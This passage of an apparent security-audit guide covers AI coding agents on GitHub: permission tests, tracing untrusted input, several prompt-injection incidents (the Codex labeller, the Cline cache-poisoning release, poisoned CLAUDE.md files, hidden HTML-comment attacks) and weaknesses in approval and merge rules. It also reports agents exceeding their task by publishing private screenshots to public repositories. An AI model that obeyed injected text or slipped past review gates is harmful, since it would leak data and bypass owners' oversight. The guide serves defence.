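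The product has since left preview, on 28 October, and is available on free and paid plans, according to Rojas (2026) in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. Agents in these workflows have read-only access by default, and separate jobs with their own permissions do the writing. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) cautions that the protections do not cover workflows with direct write permissions or custom jobs. Read-only access alone would not have prevented GitLost, because the agent was meant to post a comment and used it to leak what it could read. Restricting the agent to the repository where it answers issues is a more reliable fix.

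The other case involved no attack. On 29 September, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that developers at over 300 organisations had published more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages. In each case that Glow investigated, a developer had asked an agent to show that a visual change worked. People can attach screenshots to a pull request in the browser, but the agents worked from the command line and could not. Some of them instead put the images in a public repository and linked to them.

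At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the images included a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, over a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations used gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code review.

Glow also reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code on a private copy of the game Minesweeper. The agent wrote in its reasoning that images from a private repository would not display for reviewers, so it created a public one. This makes the explanation convincing, but Glow does not give the total number of agent sessions, so the count of 13,000 images does not show how often agents do this. Glow sells security software for employees' computers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

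In 93% of the cases, the repositories were under employees' own usernames, so even a perfect review of the company's GitHub organisation would have missed them. The agents could create public repositories in developers' personal accounts, a permission few people would think to list in the permission table. A fine-grained token tied to the company's organisation does not allow this, but that only helps if the agent cannot also find the developer's ordinary GitHub login on the same machine.

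Glow recommends starting the search for past exposures with everyone who commits to the private repositories, including people who have left. The search should cover gists (GitHub's pages for sharing snippets) and releases, because images attached to a release do not appear in the repository's file list. Scanners that look for secrets in text will miss a password in a picture. To prevent exposures, the researchers quoted in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) advise that security teams should control agents' configurations, since most agents have a setting that stops them from working unattended.

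### Testing that forbidden actions fail

The table so far records what the settings should allow. To test it, the auditor attempts some forbidden actions with the agent's credential and checks that GitHub refuses them. The auditor needs the owner's written permission and should run the tests in a throwaway repository that has the same rules as the real one but contains only fake secrets and no customer data.

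The auditor should send the requests directly with the agent's credential rather than ask the agent to send them. An agent's refusal to merge its own pull request shows how the model behaved on that occasion, but the credential may still allow the merge. The auditor should start with a request the agent is allowed to make, such as reading a file in its own repository, because an expired token would block every forbidden request and so appear to pass every test.

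| Attempt with the agent's credential | Result if the limit works |
|---|---|
| Read a private test repository outside the agent's task | GitHub reports that it does not exist |
| Push a blank line to the main branch | GitHub refuses the push |
| Merge a pull request that lacks a required approval | GitHub refuses the merge |
| Change a branch protection rule | GitHub returns error 403, "Forbidden" |
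| Push a harmless edit to a workflow file | GitHub refuses the push |
| Create an empty public repository | GitHub refuses the request |
| Have Copilot request a harmless page outside the firewall's list | The firewall blocks it and a warning appears on the pull request |

When an app lacks a permission, GitHub's response includes an `X-Accepted-GitHub-Permissions` header that names the permission the request required, and the auditor can save this as evidence. A "not found" reply could just mean that the auditor mistyped the repository's name, so someone with access should check that the same request succeeds.

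Approval tests are the easiest to misread because GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests. An agent that tries will get error 422, "Validation failed", even if it can approve other accounts' pull requests. The auditor therefore has to repeat the test on a pull request from another account. If the agent opens pull requests through an app, this approval will probably succeed, and the auditor should then check whether it makes the pull request mergeable.

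Two more tests cover the workflows. For Copilot, the auditor has the agent push a trivial change and confirms that the workflow waits for approval. For other agents, the auditor uses a fake secret and test code that reports whether the secret was present, without printing it. If it was, unreviewed code could have read a real one. The auditor also tests the firewall's gaps by sending a request from an MCP server or a setup step to an address the company owns. According to GitHub's documentation, this request should get through, and a log entry at the receiving address makes the gap much harder for the team to dismiss.

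If a forbidden action succeeds, the auditor should stop, save the request and response, reverse the change and tell the owner the same day. The auditor should also export and compare the rules from the test and real repositories, because a refusal in the test repository proves little if the real one has an extra exemption.

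## Tracing untrusted input to the agent

The permission tests show how much harm an agent could do if somebody steered it. To find out who could steer it, the auditor uses a method from software security and traces untrusted data through the system to see where it ends up. A source is text that an outsider can write, such as the body of an issue. A sink is a place where that text can do harm, such as the agent's prompt or a script that acts on the agent's answer. A guard is anything that reliably blocks the path from source to sink. An unguarded path is worth testing and will probably lead to a finding.

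It helps to list the sources of untrusted input before opening any workflow file. In a public repository, outsiders can write comments, reviews, branch names, commit messages, the titles and bodies of issues and pull requests, and the files in a pull request. Some workflows pass the whole event to the agent with an expression such as `toJson(github.event)`, which a search for `issue.body` would miss. Private repositories have untrusted sources too. The online shop's login agent has a tool server that reads support tickets, so any customer can write text that the agent will read.

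### Tracing an issue labeller

A workflow in OpenAI's public repository for its coding agent, Codex, is a good one to practise on. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, analyse a simplified version:

1. Somebody opens an issue, which starts the workflow. Anyone with a GitHub account can do this.
2. One job puts the issue's title and body into a prompt that asks Codex to choose labels and return them as JSON, a structured text format.
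3. Codex's final message becomes the job's output.
4. Another job extracts the labels from that output and runs a command to add each of them to the issue.

The sources are the title and body, and the sinks are the prompt in step 2 and the command in step 4. The packaged step that runs Codex has an `allow-users` setting that could have served as a guard by limiting who can start the agent, but the workflow sets it to `*`, which allows anyone to start it.

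Wang and colleagues call the path that ends at the prompt "prompt-to-agent". On this path, the agent may use its own tools to carry out instructions in the outsider's text. On a "prompt-to-script" path, the outsider influences the model's answer, and an ordinary script then acts on that answer. This pattern is easy to overlook because the script contains no AI and the model may have no tools.

A wrong label can cause harm if it triggers other automation. The shop's login agent, for example, begins work when a team member labels an issue "agent". If the shop also ran an automatic labeller, an outsider might get it to add that label. GitHub would usually prevent the label from starting the agent if the labeller used `GITHUB_TOKEN`, but not if it used a personal token or an app's token. The auditor should therefore check what each label triggers. The script should accept only labels from a fixed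 list that excludes "agent".

GitHub's official collection of template workflows included one that asked a model to summarise each new issue, then pasted the summary between quotation marks in a shell command. A quotation mark in the summary could end the quoted text early, and the shell would run whatever followed as a command. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows that Wang and colleagues flagged still had the old version. Copies of a template do not update automatically, so the auditor should compare them with the current original.

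Google's example workflow for its Gemini agent checked the labels that the model returned but not the issue number that came with them, so an attacker could have used a malicious issue to change the labels on someone else's issue or pull request. Google has fixed the example, of which more than 100 other workflows were copies or close imitations.

### How often the path is open

Wang and colleagues built an automatic tracer, TaintAWI, and ran it on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 workflows as vulnerable. The researchers reviewed all of them by hand and judged 496 exploitable, including 343 that were previously unknown. Of the 496, 419 had prompt-to-script paths and 103 had prompt-to-agent paths; 26 had both. In 429 cases, the untrusted input came from the title or body of an issue.

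The tracer found 881 workflows with a risky path before it took guards into account. Of these, 362 (41%) had an effective guard. Most of these guards were caller restrictions built into the action, GitHub's name for a packaged step that workflows can reuse. Only 56 workflows had an effective check that their own developers had added.

This suggests that an action's default behavior matters a lot. GitHub's `ai-inference` action, which sends a prompt to a model, has no caller restriction. It appears in 795 of the workflows and accounts for 393 of the confirmed cases. Claude Code's action has a caller restriction and accounts for only 13 cases, though it appears in 5,212 workflows. The comparison is rough because people use the two actions for different jobs and copies of GitHub's flawed template inflate the count for `ai-inference`. Still, an auditor short of time should probably start with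 workflows that use an action without a caller restriction.

"Exploitable" here means that the researchers found an open path when they read the workflow, not that they attacked it or that the model would have followed injected instructions. TaintAWI assumes that any outside text in a prompt can influence the whole answer, which is sensible for a search but overstates the danger in some cases. The researchers acknowledge that a missing secret or a repository's own policies could also make an attack fail. The tool can also miss paths through complicated scripts or newly released actions. By publication, the researchers had received 26 responses from maintainers, who had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases.

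They also compared TaintAWI with four other scanners:

| Scanner | Alerts | Confirmed cases found, of 496 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 |
| Aikido's OpenGrep rules | 1,658 | 73 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 |
| Argus | 831 | 66 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 |

The other scanners missed most of the cases because they trace outside text only as far as the prompt. In 393 of the 496 workflows, the harm happens entirely in a script that acts on the agent's answer, so those scanners could not detect it.

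The comparison favors TaintAWI because it uses 496 cases that TaintAWI itself found. The researchers gave CodeQL and Argus TaintAWI's list of prompt inputs, but not its rules for following the model's answer. They also examined 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised and found 13 real paths that TaintAWI had missed. Those scanners raised thousands of such alerts, so the true number of misses is probably much higher. If a team presents a clean scan as evidence, the auditor should ask whether the scanner follows the model's answer into later steps, and trace those steps by hand if it does not.

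The security company Aikido released the OpenGrep rules in December 2025 with its report on this kind of flaw. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected. Google's repository for its Gemini command-line agent was also affected, and Google patched it within four days.

### The Cline incident

On 21 December 2025, seventeen days after Aikido published its report, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, added a workflow with the same flaw. In it, Claude read and responded to each new issue in Cline's repository. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue. The issue's title went straight into the prompt, and Claude could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) concedes that this amounted to giving every GitHub user a shell.

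The workflow was dangerous because of the cache, where GitHub Actions stores files so that later jobs don't have to download or build them again. Workflows that run on a repository's default branch share one cache, and they can write to it even if their files contain nothing about caching. A permission table would have made the workflow look fairly safe, because its token could read the code and write to issues but could not push a commit, and the job had no release credentials.

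An attacker who could run commands in the triage job could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the older entries, then store altered files under the names used by Cline's nightly release workflow. The nightly job would load those files while it held the credentials for publishing Cline. GitHub had made this attack easier a month earlier, when it began discarding entries as soon as a cache exceeded 10 GB instead of once a day. The nightly credentials could also publish production releases, because the registries tie a credential to a publisher or package, not to a type of release.

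In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) says he reported all this privately to Cline on 1 January 2026. He tried three more times over the next five weeks but received only a ticket number. He noted that Cline advertised its SOC 2 compliance. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the workflows and begun replacing its credentials.

During that replacement, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which people install its command-line tool. Its staff checked npm's management page and saw no active tokens, but the exposed token wasn't listed there and still worked. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold valid Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which assured him that it had revoked everything.

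On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline says that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and posed no security risk. Likhith disagrees, because OpenClaw runs permanently in the background with broad access to the machine. The same person could have used the token to publish something much more harmful.

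#### What the evidence supports

The evidence for the links in this chain varies, though people often retell it as if all of it were proven. Khan says in a statement in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* that he tested the injection only on a copy of Cline's repository. The copy was public, and someone seems to have noticed the test. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used an archive of GitHub activity to recover a deleted issue from 28 January, in which an unknown account had tried nearly the same injection on Cline itself. Bargury concludes that whoever ran this account stole the token and published the bad release. That inference is reasonable, but SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened.

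| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An issue title can make Claude run commands | Strong: it worked in all of Khan's attempts on the copy |
| Somebody tried this on Cline's repository | Strong: the issue that Bargury recovered |
| Somebody tampered with the cache | Suggestive: nightly runs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of a cache-attack tool that Khan had published |
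| The tampered cache exposed the npm token | No public confirmation |
| Somebody published a release with the token | Confirmed by Cline |

An auditor writing up an incident like this should rate the evidence for each link separately, because readers who discover that one was a guess may stop believing the rest. The uncertainty should not delay repairs, since Cline needed to close the path whether or not this thief had used it.

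#### Cline's response

Cline removed the triage workflows and stopped its release workflows from using the cache. It replaced the long-lived npm token with credentials that GitHub Actions obtains for each run. Staff who replace a credential must now confirm that the old one no longer works, instead of relying on a management page. Cline also checked every release from 21 December to 17 February against its source code or its records of authorised releases, and found no other unauthorised releases.

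StepSecurity, the company that published Likhith's account, flagged the bad release after 14 minutes because a user account had published it by hand. According to Likhith, earlier releases had come from GitHub Actions with provenance, a signed record that links a package to its source and build. If so, the project already had a safer way to publish, but nobody had revoked the old token.

Because of this incident, auditors should also list every workflow that shares a cache with a release workflow, including those that never mention caching. They should ask for proof that revoked credentials fail when used.

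### Instruction files as a source

A pull request can contain instructions for the agent that reviews it. Coding agents load files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` as the project's own rules. If a workflow checks out the pull request's version of the repository before it starts the agent, the checkout includes any instruction file that the contributor added or edited. An outsider can therefore write the rules for the agent's review of their own change.

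*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov et al., 2026) tested this on real GitHub workflows in temporary repositories. The researchers ran eleven attacks, five times each, on workflows built around Claude, Codex, Gemini and Cline. In one attack, a pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, along with a `CLAUDE.md` saying that a separate team reviewed such code. Claude did not report the flaw, but it did when the researchers left out the `CLAUDE.md`. The attack involved no commands or secrets, so restricting the agent's tools would not have stopped it.

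The models tested were much more likely to obey hostile instructions in an instruction file than in an issue or a pull request's description. Leaving aside an attack that only ran up the owner's bill, six of the nine models refused every instruction in an issue or description. But seven obeyed both attacks in an instruction file; the exceptions were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The tested models are no longer the latest, and newer ones may do better, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was the newest Gemini in the test and it obeyed both. Testing an agent only with hostile issues therefore covers only the easier case.

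The obvious fix is to keep instruction files from untrusted branches away from the agent, but the list of such files is hard to keep complete because vendors keep adding to it. Gemini's command-line tool also loads commands from TOML files, and Claude Code's action supports custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. The researchers did not test these. Plugins raise a similar problem because they can bring in instructions and code written by people outside the company. For each plugin in the inventory, the auditor should find out who can publish a new version and whether the agent installs it without approval.

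The experiment also shows why live tests are useful. The researchers compared their results with those of three simulators that test agents against injection. Of the 14 attack routes that worked on GitHub, the best simulator predicted that 10 would fail, and the other two predicted that all 14 would. A simulated machine lacks the incidental contents of a real one. For example, the standard step that copies a repository's code onto the machine also saves the workflow's token in a file there, and one of the attacks read that file.

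### Attacks that people have posted

Demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often attackers try it. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for real attempts by searching the HTML comments in about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026. GitHub does not display HTML comments, but an agent reading the raw text receives them. Nakibly and Babo filtered the results with language models, reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand, and found 2,281 with hidden text meant for an AI system. Only 43 of these were attacks, or about one for every 3.3 million items searched.

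The attackers had chosen their targets. More than half of the attacks addressed an agent that the project itself ran for triage, review or testing, and nine named that agent's own tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently read the workflow file. Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets. On 3 April, somebody targeted the labelling agent in OpenAI's Codex repository, the one in Wang and colleagues' example, and told it to contact an outside server and print details of its environment. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use for this purpose, but those services can receive real secrets too.

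The researchers did not establish whether any of the 43 attacks had succeeded. They replayed them all offline on five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, giving each model simulated tools and recording what it tried to do. Four of the models never followed the attackers' instructions. The smallest, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed them eight times, including in the Codex case. Teams often choose small models for jobs that run on every new issue, so the auditor should check which model the inventory lists. When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model carried out any of the attacks.

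The count is a minimum because it leaves out visible instructions, so it would have missed the Cline attack, which was in a title. A low rate across GitHub is also a poor guide to the risk for a well-known project, since 19 of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to six large technology companies.

Most of the hidden text was benign, and two-thirds of the findings were notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents, for example to show that an agent had claimed a task. Forty-seven of these notes, across ten projects, recorded an approval, a change that was ready to merge, or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can write the same note. Nakibly and Babo did not check whether the code that reads these notes verifies who wrote them, and they found no attacker copying a real one. An auditor who finds such notes should read the code that processes them, because a forged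 approval could undermine the whole review gate.

### Comparing the guards

Isbarov and colleagues tested several guards against nine of their attacks, all delivered through pull requests. They also counted how many of five legitimate review tasks the agent could still complete.

| Guard | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Keep the workflow's token off the disk | 6 | 5 |
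| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, from the checkout | 3 | 4 |
| The three guards above together | 2 | 4 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

Setting `persist-credentials: false` in the workflow file keeps the token off the disk. It takes one line and had no downside in these tests, so there is little reason to leave it out.

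**Caller restrictions** did best, but they work by refusing to serve outsiders, which defeats the purpose of a workflow that answers the public's issues. They also check who started the agent, not who wrote the text it reads, so an outsider's issue still reaches the agent if a maintainer assigns it or, as in GitLost, an automation does. The setting also needs testing, since Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* reports bypasses of some non-default configurations that let any outsider start the agent.

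**Separate jobs** keep secrets and write access away from the agent by giving them only to a later job that acts on its answer. This limits what a prompt-injected agent can do directly. But the Codex labeller already had separate jobs, and the later one simply carried out the agent's answer. Cline's triage and release workflows were also separate, but they shared a cache. The auditor should list everything that passes from the agent's job to any other, including outputs, files and cached data, and treat all of it as something an outsider may have written.

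**Read-only tokens** prevent an agent from changing code, and every agent that only reads or comments should have one. They do not stop it from leaking what it can read, as GitLost showed, or from writing a misleading review. All nine attacks therefore still worked when the agent could only advise. An attack counted as successful if it leaked a credential, ran up the bill or corrupted the review, none of which requires merging anything. Removing the agent's power to merge is still worthwhile, provided that the person who merges does not simply trust its review.

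**Fixed output formats** are the main defence against prompt-to-script attacks. Ordinary code outside the model should check every field of the answer against a list of allowed values and reject anything else. Google's example shows what happens when one field is not checked. An answer can pass this check and still be false. One attack that Nakibly and Babo found told a Microsoft project's triage agent to return `allow_triage=true`, which is what the agent would return for an honest issue. They advise never letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate, and an auditor should treat any workflow that allows this as unguarded at that point.

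**Instructions to ignore injected text** are the easiest measure to add, and many of the vulnerable workflows relied on them. Wang and colleagues do not count them as guards because nothing outside the model enforces them. The tests above show that models often do resist injected text, but this depends on the model and on where the text appears, and a vendor's update could suddenly change it. An auditor can note such an instruction as helpful but should not mark the path as blocked on that basis.

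I would be equally careful with Wang and colleagues' suggestion to give the agent only the issue's number and let it fetch the text with a restricted command. This separates the text from the maintainers' instructions, which may help the model tell them apart, but the agent still reads everything the outsider wrote. A scanner that follows text through the workflow file would probably report no path from the issue to the agent, so the auditor has to add whatever the agent fetches to the trace.

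### Testing a path

After writing down the trace, the auditor can test the open paths in the throwaway repository used for the permission tests. A harmless instruction is enough. The auditor might open an issue that describes an ordinary bug and also asks for a made-up label, "audit-marker", then check whether the label appears. The auditor should repeat the request in each source on the list, including an instruction file in a pull request.

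The test issue or pull request has to come from an account with no access to the repository. Isbarov and colleagues learned this from an attack that moved a release tag to unreviewed code in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When they repeated it from an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow needed. A test from an employee's account would have produced an alarming finding about an attack that no outsider could carry out. (The path was still open to anyone who could push a branch, which may matter to a company that worries about its own staff.)

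A few refusals are weak evidence that an agent will resist an attack. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that if an attack fails five times out of five, its true success rate could be as high as 43%. If the agent resists but no guard blocks the path, the auditor should report the missing guard and say how many attempts the agent refused. The owner can then decide whether to rely on the model's judgement alone.

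The auditor should also look for past injection attempts. Searching issues for suspicious phrases works badly, because most matches are people discussing prompt injection. When Nakibly and Babo tried it on a month of GitHub activity, 116 of 123 candidates were false alarms. Searching the raw text for hidden comments works better, and the researchers have released their tool for this, `ipi-scan`. The auditor should discount text from the repository's own templates, which accounted for 60% of the items their classifiers flagged. The search should include closed issues, since an agent can still read them. When the researchers checked in November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact.

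## Checking the rules for approval and merging

If a hostile instruction gets past every safeguard on an agent's input, the review gate must keep the resulting change out of the main branch. The auditor reads the gate's settings and then attempts merges that the gate should block, because several settings restrict less than their names suggest.

GitHub has two systems for setting approval and merge rules, and a repository can use both. The older system, branch protection rules, applies only one rule to a branch at a time, and only administrators can view the rules. Microsoft's *Create and manage repository rulesets* explains that several of the newer rulesets can cover the same branch, and the strictest setting applies. Anyone who can read a repository can view its active rulesets by adding `/rules` to its web address.

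Auditors can get better evidence from GitHub's API. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules*, one request returns every active ruleset rule for a branch, including those set by the organisation. It leaves out rulesets that are disabled or in "evaluate" mode, which is for trials. Another request returns a ruleset's bypass list, the accounts that may ignore its rules, but only to someone who can edit the ruleset. An auditor with read-only access gets a reply that omits the list, which is easy to mistake for an empty list. An administrator therefore has to export the list and the ruleset's history while the auditor watches.

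### Who has to approve

A repository can require pull requests without requiring anyone to approve them, so the auditor checks that the number of required approvals is at least one. GitHub counts approvals from accounts with write access, and some of those accounts may belong to agents. A reviewer can block a merge by requesting changes, but anyone with write access can dismiss that review unless administrators have restricted who can dismiss reviews.

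**Code owners** are the people or teams that a file named `CODEOWNERS` makes responsible for parts of a repository. The file only suggests reviewers until an administrator turns on "Require review from Code Owners". After that, one owner's approval is enough, however many the file names. Suppose the online shop's file contains these lines:

```
*              @shop/developers
/login/        @shop/login-reviewers
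/login/tests/
```

The last line in the CODEOWNERS file that matches the login tests takes precedence, and it lists no owner. Any account with write access can therefore approve changes to those tests, which an agent might edit when it cannot get one to pass.

GitHub's *About code owners* describes several other ways the protection can lapse. GitHub skips lines with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the named user lacks write access. SSW, a software consultancy, says a pull request may show no warning of such mistakes and recommends listing them with `gh api repos/OWNER/REPO/codeowners/errors`. That command won't flag the shop's last line, because GitHub allows a path to have no owner.

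The `CODEOWNERS` file needs an owner too. GitHub applies the version on the target branch, so a pull request that edits the file can change who must approve later pull requests, though not who must approve itself. GitHub looks for the file in `.github/`, then the repository's top folder, then `docs/`, and uses the first it finds. If the shop keeps its file in the top folder, a new one in `.github/` would silently override it. The safest arrangement is to keep the file in `.github/` and give that whole folder an owner.

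A newer rule can require more than one approval from a particular team. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files. The auditor should check the number of approvals required, because a setting of zero adds the team to the pull request without requiring its approval. The auditor should also test the file patterns, because GitHub describes their syntax as that of `.gitignore` files on one page and as `fnmatch` on another. A lone `*` can cover files in subfolders under the first but not under the second.

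### Changes made after an approval

If administrators turn on **dismissal of stale approvals**, GitHub records the differences between the branches when a reviewer approves and cancels the approval if those differences change. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* points out that without this setting, an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge. An agent could also do this unintentionally while responding to a last comment.

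**The latest-push rule** requires approval from someone other than the account that pushed last. Houwing explains in *What's GitHub's new require approval of the most recent push policy* that GitHub introduced it to stop people from slipping in changes during a review and approving these themselves. The rule matters more when agents have their own accounts. The agent is then the author of the pull request, and only this rule would stop a developer from adding a commit and approving the result. The rule does not help when the developer tells the agent what to push, because the agent then pushes last, so the developer can still approve it.

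On its own, the latest-push rule leaves older approvals in place, so a new approval can count alongside one given to earlier code. GitHub's documentation recommends dismissing stale approvals if a team is worried that unapproved content could enter approved pull requests. It makes sense to turn on both settings in repositories where agents submit changes.

### Required checks and merge queues

**Required checks** stop people from merging code that fails its tests, if the results are genuine. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* says that any person or integration with write access can set the state of any check. An agent with a suitable credential could therefore report that its own tests had passed. To prevent this, an administrator can name the app that must supply each result.

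Naming GitHub Actions as the source of a check is not enough if the agent can edit the workflow that runs the tests. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a skipped check counts as a pass, so the agent could add a condition that stops the test job from running. An organisation can instead require a workflow kept in another repository that the agent cannot edit. GitHub ignores any filters in that workflow that would limit it to certain branches or files. The agent may still be able to weaken the test files, so those need a code owner.

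A check can also pass against an old version of the main branch. The "strict" setting prevents this by requiring the pull request's branch to be up to date with the main branch before the merge. On busy branches, a **merge queue** serves the same purpose by testing each change together with the latest main branch and the changes ahead of it in the queue. This prevents two changes that work separately from breaking the software together, but it adds no review.

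Auditors should check the merge queue setting "Require all queue entries to pass required checks". If it is off, according to the enterprise version of GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, only the last commit in a group, which contains all the group's changes, has to pass. One agent's change could then break a test, the next agent's change could delete that test, and both would merge.

Some companies use a merge queue from a vendor other than GitHub. One such vendor, Mergify, asks customers to exempt its app from every ruleset that covers a queued branch, then reads the rules and applies them itself. It tells customers to rewrite any rule it does not support, so the auditor has to compare GitHub's rules with Mergify's conditions. Mergify's *Merge protections honor GitHub's "require approval of most recent push"* (2026) announced in June that the app had only just begun to add the latest-push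 rule automatically. A company that relied on that rule earlier in the year should check what its queue merged.

### Covered branches and bypass lists

A ruleset protects only branches whose names match its patterns. In these patterns, `*` does not match a slash, so `release/*` covers `release/november` but not `release/2026/november`. The auditor should request the active rules for each branch that leads to a release instead of inferring them from the patterns.

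Branch rules do not cover tags. If a team builds releases from tags such as v1.2.3, an agent that can write to the repository might put the next version's tag on an unreviewed commit in its own branch. The release workflow would then build that commit even though nobody merged it. A tag ruleset can limit who creates, moves and deletes release tags.

The bypass list can undo everything above. It can include administrators, teams, apps, Dependabot and even everyone with the write role. In May, GitHub (2026) added individual users, and mentioned service accounts as a use for this. Each entry also has a mode:

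| Mode | What the account can do | What the auditor asks |
|---|---|---|
| For pull requests only | Merge a pull request that breaks the rules, but not push directly | Who used this, and why? |
| Always | Push directly as well | Why is a pull request not enough? |
| Exempt | Skip the rules silently | Could the account do its work without this? |

GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) recommends "exempt" for trusted, high-volume automation. A coding agent is high-volume but not necessarily trusted, and exempting it would remove the prominent audit signals that an ordinary bypass leaves. Administrators are exempt from the older branch protection rules by default, but enabling "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" applies the rules to them too.

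Bypass lists can contain entries that are no longer needed. In November 2025, GitHub began letting administrators add Copilot's agent to these lists because it could not comply with every rule, such as a requirement to sign commits (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets*, 2025). The agent has signed its commits since April 2026 (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026), so an entry added for this reason can be removed.

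For a ruleset, the main values to look for in the exported settings are:

| Setting | Field in the export | Value to question |
|---|---|---|
| Required approvals | `required_approving_review_count` | 0 |
| Code-owner approval | `require_code_owner_review` | `false` |
| Dismissal after new commits | `dismiss_stale_reviews_on_push` | `false` |
| Approval of the latest push | `require_last_push_approval` | `false` |
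| Source of a required check | `integration_id` | Missing |
| Merge queue | `grouping_strategy` | `HEADGREEN` |
| Covered branches | `conditions` | A pattern that misses a release branch |
| Bypass list | `bypass_actors` | Any agent, or any entry nobody can explain |

### Copilot's merge limits, and other agents

GitHub does not let Copilot cloud agent approve or merge any pull request, including its own, and the person who asked for the change cannot supply the required approval. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* says the requester cannot approve the pull request, while GitHub's guide to reviewing Copilot's work says the requester can, but the approval won't count. Because the two pages disagree, the auditor should test whether the pull request becomes mergeable after the requester tries to approve it, rather than whether the requester can submit an approval.

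These pages describe the person who asked for the pull request or assigned the issue, but not a colleague who later asks Copilot for another commit and then approves the pull request. Copilot lists that colleague as the commit's co-author, so the auditor can find such cases, but would need to test whether GitHub counts the approval.

GitHub documents the limit on requesters only for Copilot. For other agents, the result depends mostly on whose account opens the pull request:

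| Arrangement | Author on GitHub | Can the requester supply the required approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot | No |
| Agent with its own account, such as Devin | The agent | Yes, unless another rule prevents it |
| Agentic workflow | The workflow's bot or app | Yes, unless another rule prevents it |
| Agent using a developer's account | The developer | No, because authors cannot approve their own pull requests |

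When an agent uses a developer's GitHub account, its work appears under the developer's name, and only another account can approve its pull requests. But the agent can approve and merge colleagues' pull requests wherever the developer can, as happened at Bashi AI.

Unlike Copilot, which has limits, some vendors' apps are meant to be exempt from the rules. Mintlify, a documentation service, explains how to add its app to the bypass list of every ruleset on the branch it publishes from, so that the app can merge without reviews or checks. This may be acceptable in a repository that contains only help pages, but if the repository also contains the shop's login code, the bypass applies to changes to that code too.

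### Letting Copilot's review count

In September 2026, GitHub introduced a public preview in which an approval from Copilot code review, its reviewing agent, can count towards the required number. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* explains that the option is off by default and that administrators control it at three levels:

- An enterprise can keep it off everywhere or let its organisations decide.
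- An organisation can turn it on or off for all repositories, enable it for some, or leave the choice to repository administrators.
- A repository can turn it on or off and limit the file paths that Copilot may approve.

If somebody pushes new commits after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready, but that assessment does not count as an approval.

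The best argument for using the option is that some required approvals achieve little. A developer who gets a dozen spelling corrections a day will probably start approving them unread, and an agent that reads each one may catch more. Using the agent would also leave people more time to review changes to the login code. A company could write this into its policy and still comply with SOC 2.

There is more reason to keep requiring a person's approval when the author is also an agent. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot code review could automatically review pull requests by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's pages on the new approvals list no exception for these pull requests. If Copilot's approval counts for them, a developer could ask Copilot for a change, let Copilot approve it, and merge it without anyone reading the code. GitHub's rule that the requester can't approve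 the change would then achieve nothing, and the change would fail SLSA's Level 4.

A pull request can also influence the agent that reviews it. According to GitHub's guide, Copilot code review reads custom instructions, including `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, from the pull request's own branch. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it may also expose Copilot to the instruction-file attacks that Isbarov and colleagues ran on other agents.

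Copilot also skips some files. A copy of GitHub's page *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review* lists `package-lock.json`, which records the exact versions of a project's dependencies, and `jest.config.js`, which configures its tests. Qodo's *GitHub Copilot code review*, from a competing vendor, also mentions excluded dependency files, logs and SVG images. Copilot would therefore skip the file that shows what is being installed in routine dependency updates, even though these updates seem well suited to automatic approval. A company may also have hidden other files, quite possibly its most sensitive ones, through Copilot's content exclusion settings, which GitHub says apply to code review too.

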